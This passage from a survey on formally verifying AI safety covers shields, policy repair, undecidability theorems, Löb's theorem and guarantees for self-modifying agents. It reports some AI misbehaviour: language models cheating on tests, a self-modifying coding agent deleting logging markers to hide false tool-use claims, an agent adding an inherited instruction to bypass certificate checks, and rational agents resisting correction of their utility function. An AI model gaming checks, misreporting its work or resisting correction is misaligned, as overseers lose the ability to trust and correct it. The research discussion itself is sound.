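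The car's barrier comes from a formula in elementary physics. Nobody has such a formula for most robots, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as the barrier or Lyapunov function. As Marzari and colleagues point out, the verifier then has to prove that the conditions hold for that network, which is also difficult.

### Shields

A *shield* is a program that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces those that would lead into the losing set, so the policy itself doesn't have to be safe. In a small discrete environment with a known transition model, a designer can compute that set exactly.

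Suppose a cart runs toward a wall on a track divided into cells. At each step it can slow down by one cell per step, hold its speed or speed up by one, and then it moves. The computation starts with a list of the crash states and repeatedly adds every state in which all three actions lead to a state already on the list, until nothing new appears. At a speed of 3, for example, the cart covers 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 cells while braking, so the list includes every state with that speed and a gap of 3 cells or less.

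Suppose the cart has a gap of 5 and a speed of 2. If the policy proposes speeding up, the next state would have a gap of 2 and a speed of 3, which is on the list, so the shield blocks the action. Holding the speed would lead to a gap of 3 at a speed of 2, from which the cart can still stop, so the shield allows that action.

If the transition model is correct and the cart starts in a state outside the list, the cart never crashes under any policy, even one that learned the wrong goal in training. But the shield only keeps the policy out of the states on the list, so a shielded CoinRun policy could avoid every enemy and still run past the coin.

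The method needs a list of states, so state explosion limits it. A robot arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, and dividing each into 100 steps gives 10²⁴ states. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated shielding for reinforcement learning mainly in small discrete environments.

### Repairing a policy that fails verification

When verification fails, a developer can retrain the policy, but that may introduce new faults elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues present ReachECO, a system that changes the policy only where the proof fails. It works with policies that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. This removes one source of growing error, because the action is known exactly and the verifier has to bound only the movement that follows. The policies in their experiments are logic circuits trained by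 ordinary reinforcement learning.

ReachECO first runs closed-loop reachability, including the states between decisions. When a set of states could lead to a violation, it searches for another action in those states that avoids the violation. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches for an action that lets the system stay safe for two steps, then three, and so on. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver chooses one action per cell that satisfies them all. ReachECO then verifies the changed policy again from the earliest step that the repair affects.

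Kresse and colleagues prove that a policy certified in this way is safe in the model, and that the procedure always ends. It can return "unknown" when the bounds are too loose or the search leaves out the right action, so that answer doesn't mean that the policy is unsafe or that no repair exists.

In the first task, the car followed another that moved at constant speed. The reward was up to 10 per step for gentle driving, with a penalty of 2,000 for a collision. The five trained policies still crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 test runs each. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for runs of any length. The proof covered about 96% of the starting states in which the gap was below 100 metres and the car was closing in but could still avoid a crash. Repair and proof took about 19 seconds per policy when the system was given only the definition of a collision, and 2 seconds when it was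 also given the exact losing set. None of the repaired policies crashed in testing, and their average total reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so the original reward already favoured safer driving than training had produced.

Kresse and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by retraining a conventional neural network on this task, with the smallest gap so far in the run as its reward. The idea comes from signal temporal logic, in which a formula can be used to score each run by how far it is from a violation, as Manganaris and colleagues explain. Performance fell sharply in some of the five training runs, and none of the resulting policies avoided every collision in testing. Retraining the circuit policies on corrected examples until they passed verification did produce certified policies, but it changed the action in 97% of states, compared with 8% for ReachECO given the same information.

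The second task was docking a spacecraft with a speed limit that becomes stricter near the dock. ReachECO certified three policies for more than 850 steps, until the spacecraft had docked. No entrant in a 2025 verification competition had verified this benchmark for its full set of starting states, which was smaller than ReachECO's. Before repair, one of the three policies was unsafe in about a quarter of test runs from the certified starting region. Repairing it took about an hour and changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Another policy needed no changes.

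In the third task, a car had to steer around two obstacles. The original policy was safe in all 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 of the policy's 40,000 cells in 42 seconds, and the policy could then be proved safe. Kresse and colleagues can't say whether those cells contained a real danger that the tests had missed or loose bounds had caused a false alarm. The tests can't settle this, because 1,000 runs without a violation only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

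All these proofs rely on exact equations of motion. In the first task, the car ahead never brakes, and the policy receives the true gap and speed. The braking limit of 100 m/s² is about ten times what an ordinary car can manage. At 10 m/s², a car closing in at 20 m/s needs 20 metres to avoid a collision instead of 2, so a policy certified for the benchmark could crash on a road. The tasks have only two to four state variables, and the verifier uses bounds that Kresse and colleagues worked out separately for each task. They call handling larger systems the most important remaining challenge.

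### Policies with memory

The policies in these experiments choose an action from the current state alone. Many other policies have a memory, because a single observation doesn't contain enough information. A robot that has just seen someone walk behind a pillar should act differently from one that hasn't, even if both now see only the pillar.

To verify a policy with memory, the verifier has to consider every memory state that a real history could produce. Marzari and colleagues explain that this set is very hard to describe. A loose over-approximation includes memory states that no history produces, and these cause false alarms. Most existing methods instead follow the policy for a fixed number of steps, which gives no guarantee about longer histories. When several agents act at once, the number of combined states of the agents also grows exponentially with each agent added.

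Transformers pose a further problem for verification because they work directly on histories of varying length. The language models that cheated on their programming tests are transformers. A chatbot's next response depends on the whole conversation so far, and its environment includes the user, whose replies no one can describe with equations of motion.

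## Undecidability results and what they rule out

Each proof so far covers one system, and some took a great deal of work. Theorems from the 1930s to the 1950s rule out a far more convenient alternative, a single program that could examine any AI system and report whether it is safe. Several papers conclude from them that nobody can verify advanced AI, but many of these conclusions need assumptions beyond the theorems.

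### Rice's theorem

Suppose the safety property is that a program never outputs a certain forbidden string, whatever its input. A perfect checker would read the code of any program, always finish, and always report correctly whether the program has this property. Such a checker could also solve the *halting problem*, which is the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops on a given input.

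Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves the halting problem. If one did, someone could use it to write a program D that reads another program's code, checks whether that program would stop when given its own code as input, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, D would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is impossible.

Now take any program M and any input w, and write a new program N that ignores its own input and does two things in order:

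1. Run M on w without displaying anything.
2. Output the forbidden string.

N reaches the second step only if M stops, so N is safe exactly when M runs forever on w. A perfect checker could therefore solve the halting problem by checking whether N is safe. No program can solve the halting problem, so no perfect checker exists.

The general theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. It doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting. In the general proof, the second step of N imitates a chosen program. That program must lack the property if a program that runs forever has it, as it does here, and must have the property otherwise.

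Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about all programs. A verifier that sometimes answers "don't know" can't be complete, but it can still be sound, always finish and prove many programs safe.

### Safe programs without a proof

Some papers also appeal to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. According to the theorem, if a formal system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has proofs that a program can check, then there are statements it can neither prove nor refute.

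Rice's theorem implies that in any sound formal system, some safe programs have no proof of their safety. Suppose every safe program had such a proof. A checker could then alternate between searching through all possible proofs and running the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer. It would eventually find a proof if the program is safe, or see the forbidden string if it is unsafe. The checker could therefore decide whether any program is safe, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible.

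For example, a program could search all the proofs in a formal system F and output the forbidden string if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1. If F is consistent, the program is safe. But F cannot prove that the program is safe, because Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger system can prove it, though that system leaves other programs undecided.

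In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that any framework for reasoning about a general AI must contain Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and so must leave some true safety statements unproved. That conclusion follows, but showing that the safety of a particular AI system has no proof would require a connection like the one between the search program and the consistency of F. Nobody has found such a connection for a real AI system.

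Gumbau Mezquita also describes a dilemma in which first-order logic is too weak to contain Peano arithmetic and second-order logic has no complete method of proof. The first claim is wrong because Peano arithmetic is itself a first-order theory. Its axioms also fit some structures other than the whole numbers, but anything provable from them is true of the whole numbers.

### From arbitrary programs to one machine

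*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can decide, for all programs and inputs, whether running a program will harm people. The proof constructs a program that runs an arbitrary program and then a procedure that harms people, so it does harm if and only if the arbitrary program halts. An algorithm that could always predict harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

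The argument about superintelligence depends on the assumptions that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and that the state of the world, which is its input, may contain any program. Predicting the machine would then mean predicting arbitrary programs. But this follows only if the machine carries out whatever program it encounters, including any harmful instructions, rather than just being able to simulate it.

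A program can have undecidable behaviour and still be provably safe. For example, suppose an interpreter runs any program it receives, holds back the output until the program finishes, and prints the output only if it doesn't contain a forbidden string. No algorithm can decide in every case whether the interpreter will print anything. Yet the proof that it never prints the forbidden string takes one line, because its only print instruction comes after the check. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will have undecidable behaviour, but that alone would not make a particular safety property of the system undecidable.

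The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made a similar objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which notes that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers could also build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provably safe AI, likewise replies that engineers don't need to verify software in general, because they can design their systems so that a proof is possible. CSER concedes that a complex program's consequences may still be very hard to predict in practice.

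Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification but reject it because it works only for restricted programs and inputs. They write that a superintelligent machine would use a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any program, and would take the state of the world as its input. The first reason is weak, since the formally verified seL4 kernel is written mostly in C, which is Turing-complete. The second is more serious, but the difficulty lies in describing the world and defining harm accurately, which is a different problem from undecidability.

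Their definition of containment is also strict, since it requires a guard to block the machine whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise. In the Max Planck Society's press release *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, co-author Iyad Rahwan calls such a containment algorithm "unusable". But a guard could be given an hour to prove an action harmless and block the action if it failed. If its definition of harm and its model of the world were correct, this guard would never approve a harmful action. Alfonseca and colleagues say that even the best case leaves a small positive error rate, but this guard's only errors would be blocking harmless actions.

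*Busy beavers*, small abstract computers that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, illustrate how hard it can be to prove whether a program ever stops. At one time, about 40 machines with only five internal states were believed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled whether each five-state machine stops, using a computer-checked proof. The general problem is undecidable, so larger machines will always need new arguments.

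### Systems that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no checker works for arbitrary AI systems. (Their proof sketch assumes that a program that runs forever lacks the property, so applying it to the forbidden string requires swapping its two cases, but the conclusion is the same.) They propose building systems from parts with proven properties and making every system stop after a limited number of steps. A single pass through a neural network always finishes, but an agent that calls the network in a loop might not, so a counter would force it to stop.

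If every input has L bits and the system always stops, the question is decidable, because a checker can run the system on all 2ᴸ inputs and pass each output to a "judge", a function that decides whether the output is acceptable. But there are usually far too many inputs to try, as there are with the texts a reward model could be given. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge as a filter during use and replacing any output it rejects with an approved one.

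They also write that making halting decidable makes other properties decidable, but this is true only if the number of inputs is also limited. For example, a program could take a whole number n, run M on w for n steps, and output the forbidden string if M has stopped by then and "OK" otherwise. This program stops on every input, but it is safe for all n exactly when M never stops on w, so no checker can decide whether every program of this kind is safe.

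Another of their proposals is to subtract a growing time penalty from the reward:

U = R − αe^(βt).

If R is at most 100, α = 1 and β = 0.1 per step, the penalty exceeds any possible reward from step 47 onward. This only makes continuing unattractive for a system that maximises U. It does not guarantee halting, although Melo and colleagues say it does, because a trained policy may pursue something else, as CoinRun showed. The counter works whatever the policy has learned.

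Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always stops isn't necessarily aligned, and that defining the judge is the main difficulty. A filter for one forbidden string would let through the same text written backwards. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Ball and colleagues, who construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell some harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Finite computers

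Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it returns to an earlier state without new input, it will repeat itself forever, so running it for 2ᵐ steps shows whether it ever stops. For one megabit, that is about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ steps. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ as a more tractable limit, but checking that many states at a billion per second would take 38 million years.

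These figures apply to checking states one at a time. The inductive invariant for the water tank covered infinitely many levels in a few lines, so a huge number of states doesn't by itself make a proof impractical. The finite-memory reply shows that some algorithm would eventually give the answer, but a practical proof depends on whether the system has structure that the proof can exploit.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed finite machine is decidable, but argues that the safety of a system on *all possible* finite hardware is not. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. The theorem's proof again uses the halting problem. It describes a complete run of a program in a sentence that some finite structure satisfies only if the program stops.

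Trakhtenbrot's theorem also rules out only a method that works for every sentence, so some claims about infinitely many finite systems can still be proved. For example, Cao and colleagues proved that their protocols are correct for any number of computers. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast in the worst case, given a standard assumption in complexity theory. A verifier can still be sound and fast if the developer gives up completeness.

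### Changing systems and their supervisors

The second half of Gumbau Mezquita's paper concerns systems that rewrite themselves, using an update rule that turns each version's code into the next version's. The paper proves that for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every version whether the update will change it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe. This follows from Rice's theorem.

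The paper then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if the current one is known to be safe, but its own example contradicts this. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update produces a program that answers no input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" is correct. The undecidable question in the example is whether the current version is safe, which the conclusion assumes is known.

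The paper also claims that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. But the filtered interpreter could keep rewriting the rest of its code forever and remain provably safe, as long as nothing could alter or bypass the filter. The theorem excludes such update rules because it assumes the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. As stated, it also assumes a program with no output is unsafe, so it would need a small change to apply to the forbidden string.

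Another theorem in the paper concerns verifiers that observe finitely many outputs. A system can behave well on every input such a verifier observes and badly on the others, even if the set of observed inputs grows with each version. This correctly describes the limits of testing. Gumbau Mezquita extends it to every computable verifier, but a verifier that reads code can cover infinitely many inputs, as the proof about 2x + 8y did.

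The same assumption weakens the argument about supervisors. Gumbau Mezquita reasons that a supervisor must be as general as the AI it checks, so it needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. But a small proof checker can check a proof about a far more complicated program. The AI system then has to supply the proof, and the checker will reject some safe actions because no proof is available.

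### A program that consults its own verifier

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent under the following definitions:

- A *safe* system never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
- A *trusted* system is one that people assume to be safe.
- An *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

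In the simplest version of the proof, a system A predicts whether programs always stop, and A itself always finishes. A program G runs A on G's own code. G runs forever if A predicts that G always stops, and stops immediately otherwise. If A is safe, it can't predict that G always stops, because the prediction would then be false. G therefore stops, and anyone who trusts A can work this out. A human can thus solve a problem that A can't, so A is not an AGI.

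The human's proof assumes that A is safe. A could make the same assumption and follow the same steps, but announcing the conclusion would make it false. A second safe system could correctly report that G stops. A human could not correctly predict the behavior of a program that took the human's prediction and did the opposite. The result therefore depends on whose prediction G uses, and it doesn't show that people reason better than machines. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

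The result also holds when the question is only whether a program stops within T steps. The human proof that it doesn't is still only a few lines long, but A can't give that answer unless it runs for nearly T steps. The problem also remains if A may state probabilities that are off by up to 0.25. There is still a program that stops with a probability of at least 99% and on which A always abstains.

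Panigrahy and Sharan note that these are worst cases, and that a safe system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their definition of safety is about false claims, so it doesn't cover a robot that breaks mugs without making any claims. The theorem also doesn't rule out verifying a reward function that never consults the verifier. Self-reference matters more for a system that has to certify itself or its successors, because Löb's theorem also limits what such a system can prove.

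### Conclusions that need other evidence

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys more than 40 impossibility results and finds that some are too specific or rely on implicit assumptions that limit their use. It still concludes that results like Rice's and Gödel's rule out 100% guarantees of security. This conclusion holds for methods meant to work for every system. Someone has to study a particular system to show that it is unsafe, that its safety has no proof, or that finding a proof would take too many resources.

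Claims about typical systems also need measurements. Verifiers fail on many small vision transformers, which is stronger evidence about current neural networks than any worst-case theorem, although better methods could succeed.

Großmann concludes that safety takes continuing work and that verifying a property once can't settle it. Großmann considers worst-case results the right standard for guarantees that have to hold everywhere. But the case for continuing work rests mostly on two other reasons: people's values differ and change, partly under the influence of AI systems, and rare failures add up over many uses.

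A system can also change its surroundings in harmful ways while meeting its specification exactly. Großmann cites work by Ensign and colleagues on software that decides where to send police. Officers record more crime wherever they go, and the software learns from these records and sends more officers to the same places. This can happen even if every record is accurate, and the software may be simple enough to verify completely.

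Groups of AI systems raise a similar problem. In a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, which Großmann also cites, teams of agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann notes that such studies don't establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so they can't show that perfectly aligned agents would form a harmful group.

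These arguments are good reasons to keep monitoring AI systems after verification, but they don't invalidate an existing proof. If people discover that some state is dangerous, someone has to add it to the specification and prove that the system meets the new version.

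## Whether a guarantee survives updates, self-modification and tampering

When someone edits a reward function, the developer needs either a new proof for the edited version or an earlier proof that every permitted edit preserves the guaranteed property.

In the water tank example, the level x never exceeds 9, so the reward 10 − x is always at least 1. If a developer changes the reward to 8 − x, the reward at level 9 is −1 and the old proof no longer applies. But we can prove once that the reward c − x is at least 1 at every reachable level whenever c is at least 10. If a program then rejects any new value of c below 10, the guarantee holds through any number of edits. This argument uses an inductive invariant over versions instead of time steps. Gumbau Mezquita showed that no general method can verify this for arbitrary update rules, but it is easy for a rule this narrow.

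### Retrained reward models and policies

Retraining can change billions of weights at once, so only a proof that doesn't depend on the weights still holds afterward. A ceiling built into the last layer, such as 10 × tanh(z), holds after any retraining. A shield also works with a retrained policy, because its guarantee covers every policy. A proof that a reward model scores a given refusal above a given harmful response depends on the weights, so the developer has to run the verifier again after each update.

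Such a proof can remain valid through a few updates if the scores it compares are far enough apart. Suppose the reward function scores a refusal 0.5 points above the alternative, and the developer can prove that no single update changes this gap by more than 0.1. The refusal will still score higher after four updates, but may not after five. To keep the guarantee for longer, the developer has to limit the total change in the gap since the last full verification.

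Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that even benign fine-tuning can weaken a language model's safety. A developer therefore can't skip the new check just because the new training data look harmless.

A retrained system may also change the data for its next round of training. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that most guarantees about learning assume that the data and the evaluator don't depend on the learner. If either does, the guarantee may still hold, but its proof no longer applies.

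Some of these loops provably converge. Suppose a model has one adjustable number θ, and deploying it changes the data so that the best value becomes 1 + 0.5θ. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and the values approach 2. If the best value is 1 + 1.1θ instead, retraining gives 1, 2.1, 3.31 and so on without limit. Sengupta cites a 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues for the general case, which shows that for losses of a suitable shape, repeated retraining converges if the data depend weakly enough on the model. The developer has to know how strong this dependence is, and Sengupta says no method can estimate it during operation with a guarantee of its own.

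### The Gödel machine

A system that rewrites its own code could be required to prove that each rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a design of this kind. The machine starts with a program that acts in the environment and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms about its hardware, its own initial code, the environment and a utility function, which is usually the expected total of future rewards. The search looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

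utility of making this rewrite now > utility of continuing with the present code.

When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the present code might find later, so the machine switches only if switching now is provably better than waiting. This is why Schmidhuber calls its rewrites globally optimal, assuming that the axioms are consistent. The left-hand side includes any further rewrites the new code will make, so a single proof has to cover the whole chain of later rewrites.

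The machine can sometimes find such a proof without calculating the two utilities. For example, if a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes only a moment to carry out, it may be easy to prove that the gain outweighs the delay. In other cases the machine has to pass up a real improvement because no proof exists or because it can't find one with the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions the machine can never prove that any rewrite is useful.

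The theorem is about utility, so it preserves a safety property only as far as the utility function rewards it. If a rewrite makes a robot much faster but slightly more likely to break a mug, and the penalty for a broken mug is too small, the machine will prove that the rewrite is an improvement and adopt it. A designer could require a second proof, that the new code is safe and will apply the same requirement to its successors, but Löb's theorem makes that proof hard to get.

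### When an agent keeps its utility function

A system might also protect its reward function without being required to. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, since a future version with other goals would do less to achieve its current ones. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved a formal version of this claim and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates its future.

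In their example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent wins 60% of its games, each win is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Over an endless series of games, its expected return is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. After the switch it would have no reason to play well, and would win, say, 10% of its games. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

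| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping the function | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | With whatever function it will have by then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | With the current function, assuming its play won't change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | With the current function, allowing for the change in its play | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its function, the realistic agent keeps its function, and the ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic measure, every later policy it adopts is also optimal in the situations it actually reaches. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but never in a way that makes it do worse by the original function.

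This is one of the few results that protect a utility function permanently, and it does so without a verifier. But it relies on the strong assumptions that the agent optimises perfectly and knows exactly what each modification would do to its later behaviour. Training doesn't guarantee either, and the CoinRun policy wasn't even pursuing its reward. The theorem also doesn't stop the agent from altering the chess program so that it reports a win after every game, which would leave the utility function unchanged but feed it false information.

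The realistic agent also has a reason to resist when its designers want to correct a function they got wrong, because it expects to do worse by its current function after the correction. Everitt and colleagues list this as a problem with such agents. They add that an agent whose function is supposed to improve as it learns may turn itself into one that no longer learns.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, therefore want a self-modifying system to remain *teachable*, meaning that it can still learn from human corrections after any sequence of permitted changes to itself. A system can lose this ability without misbehaving. Suppose it learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and each change to its own code cuts the weight on corrections by 10%. After 50 changes, a correction has about 0.5% of its original effect, but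 the system may be as good at its tasks as ever, so a test of its current behaviour would miss the loss. Wang and colleagues offer mainly a conceptual argument with a small synthetic study, but they identify a real conflict. Making a reward function impossible to change prevents repair as well as tampering, so a useful guarantee has to allow authorised changes and exclude all others.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

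Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The successor will find proofs that the agent hasn't thought of, so the agent can't check its future actions one by one. The agent has to prove in T, for every action b that the successor might take, that

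if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.

By Löb's theorem, a formal system T can prove "if T proves that action b is safe, then b is safe" only if T already proves that b is safe. This holds even though the statement seems to express only confidence in T's reasoning. An agent that reasons in T can therefore approve its successor's use of T only for actions that T already proves safe. To approve it in general, the agent would need T to prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

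The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P" for some statement P, and add "P is false" to T as a new axiom.

1. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove P, because otherwise P would be true.
2. If T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. So the enlarged system has proved that it is itself consistent.
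3. Only an inconsistent system can do that. "P is false" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They call agents *tiling* if they approve building agents very similar to themselves, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for proofs of limited length, so limited computing power doesn't by itself remove the obstacle.

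An agent can get around it by building a successor with a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But then each generation has to use a weaker system than the last. If the first agent's system is 100 such steps above the weakest usable one, the chain ends after 100 successors.

A developer who wants a guarantee can also preserve a property of the code instead of a belief about safety. Suppose every action has to pass through a small proof checker for T. The first agent can prove, without assuming that T is sound, that its successor's code contains the same checker and no way around it. The developer still has to assume that T is sound, but trusting the first agent already required that assumption. This approach prevents every successor from adopting a stronger proof system, even one that would allow many more safe actions.

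Later work avoids the obstacle by using probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling theorems for probabilistic agents that maximise expected utility. In the simplest theorem, the agent chooses its entire policy at the start, and its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, not on the code that produces it. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is then another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. The two have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

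Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has planned everything in advance never has to trust a later version that knows more. Their second theorem covers agents that decide one action at a time, but such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a button twice and can't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It therefore presses red, and would benefit from a modification that forced it to press green. The theorem assumes that such coordination failures don't occur, which Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". They also say that tiling theorems are a long way from giving practical advice.

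### Testing updates instead of proving them

Recent self-modifying systems mostly replace the proof with tests. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent, built on a language model, that edits its own code, including its tools and workflow, and then attempts programming tasks. Working versions go into an archive, and later versions can branch off from any of them, so a version with a mediocre score can still have good descendants. The system's success rate on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The agents can't modify the process that selects parents and maintains the archive.

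One experiment aimed to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have used tools. The scoring program detected these false claims using special markers in the agent's log. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers. A proof about the scoring formula would not have prevented this, because the agent left the formula unchanged and removed the information it relied on.

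Tests also provide little evidence of how a change will affect later changes, which a Gödel machine's proof has to account for. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that tries to estimate this effect by judging an agent partly by its descendants. The estimate still comes from test scores, so it can share their faults.

Later versions of a system can inherit such faults. Pu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system called Hyperagents, in which one agent improves both another agent and its own methods. Roesner and Kohno added tasks to the benchmark that used self-signed security certificates, and the improving agent responded by adding a lasting instruction to bypass certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds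 of improvement on a clean benchmark.

*DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies different updates that get the same results on a test. In one of its small grid environments, an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. The existing test measures only the task reward and the number of steps. Four updates each earned 50 points in five steps, but two of them disturbed the sushi. Any rule based only on those two numbers must accept or reject all four, whatever threshold it uses.

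DoppelVet looks for a second update with the same test results as the proposed one but visibly different behaviour. It runs both from the same starting point, and a language model judges which is less safe. The model judges them twice, in opposite orders, because the order can affect its answer. If the two answers conflict, or if DoppelVet can't find a suitable second update, the system stays as it was.

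Duan and colleagues tested this on 464 starting programs, each with ten rounds of self-updates. With the existing test, 30.39% of the runs became less safe at some point. The rate was 6.68% with the best competing method and 0.43% (two runs) with DoppelVet. No DoppelVet run was less safe at the end. DoppelVet also kept about 90% of the safe updates, so its low rate didn't come simply from rejecting everything.

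These were tiny environments in which a program could try every possible update. The gain was much smaller with customer-service agents that store written notes for later use. They broke the rules in 34 of 176 conversations with DoppelVet and in 40 with the original test. The comparison is also limited because an update can be safer than the alternative and still be unsafe. Duan and colleagues say that a preference for one update doesn't certify either. Even a 0.43% risk per ten generations would build up to about a 35% chance of at least one such decline within 1,000 generations, if the risk stayed the same and each block of ten generations were independent.

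### Error budgets

The same arithmetic applies to any test with a small chance of error. If a test wrongly approves an update 1% of the time, and a developer relies on it for 100 independent updates, the chance of at least one wrong approval is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To keep the total risk below a fixed limit, the developer can make the test stricter with each update. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the errors are independent. If the allowed chance of error is 0.5% for the first update and halves with each later one, the sum never exceeds 1%, even over infinitely many updates. But halving shrinks the allowance so fast that the hundredth update would have one of about 10⁻³², and no practical test is that reliable.

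Sengupta uses a schedule that shrinks more slowly:

δₖ = δ₀ / (3.39 × k × (ln(k + 1))²).

Here δ₀ is the total budget and δₖ is the allowance for update k. With a budget of 1%, the first update gets about 0.6%, the tenth 0.005% and the hundredth 0.00014%. The constant 3.39 makes the allowances for infinitely many updates add up to δ₀. Replacing it with 2, which Sengupta calls the obvious choice, would make the total about 1.69 times the budget.

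The stricter tests need surprisingly little extra data. Suppose the developer wants to show that an update's failure rate is below 0.1% by running n random trials without a failure. An update with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass with a probability of at most about e^(−n/1000). Keeping that probability within the first update's allowance of 0.6% takes about 5,100 trials. The hundredth update's allowance of 0.00014% takes about 13,500, less than three times as many.

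The budget must also cover repeated looks at the same data. A developer who checks the results after every trial, and stops as soon as they look good, has many chances to mistake luck for improvement. *Anytime-valid* tests allow for this. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that the update is no improvement. The bettor starts with 1 unit, and the bets are arranged so that the expected wealth never grows if the claim is true. The wealth is then a supermartingale, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The developer can look as often as they like and approve the update if the wealth reaches 100.

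A budget of this kind limits the chance of approving an update that fails the tested standard, but not the harm from updates that meet it. Each of the 100 updates above could still have a failure rate of just under 0.1%. The trials also have to resemble the situations in which people will use the system.

### A self-changing agent with a frozen core

Sengupta built these tests into a coding agent called SEA. Its language model is frozen, so the system can change only a small *adapter* and a *harness* of prompts, tools and step limits. In the reported runs, the adapter is a set of probabilities for choosing among written strategy instructions. Freezing the model keeps the changes small enough to measure. A controller separate from the agent tests them.

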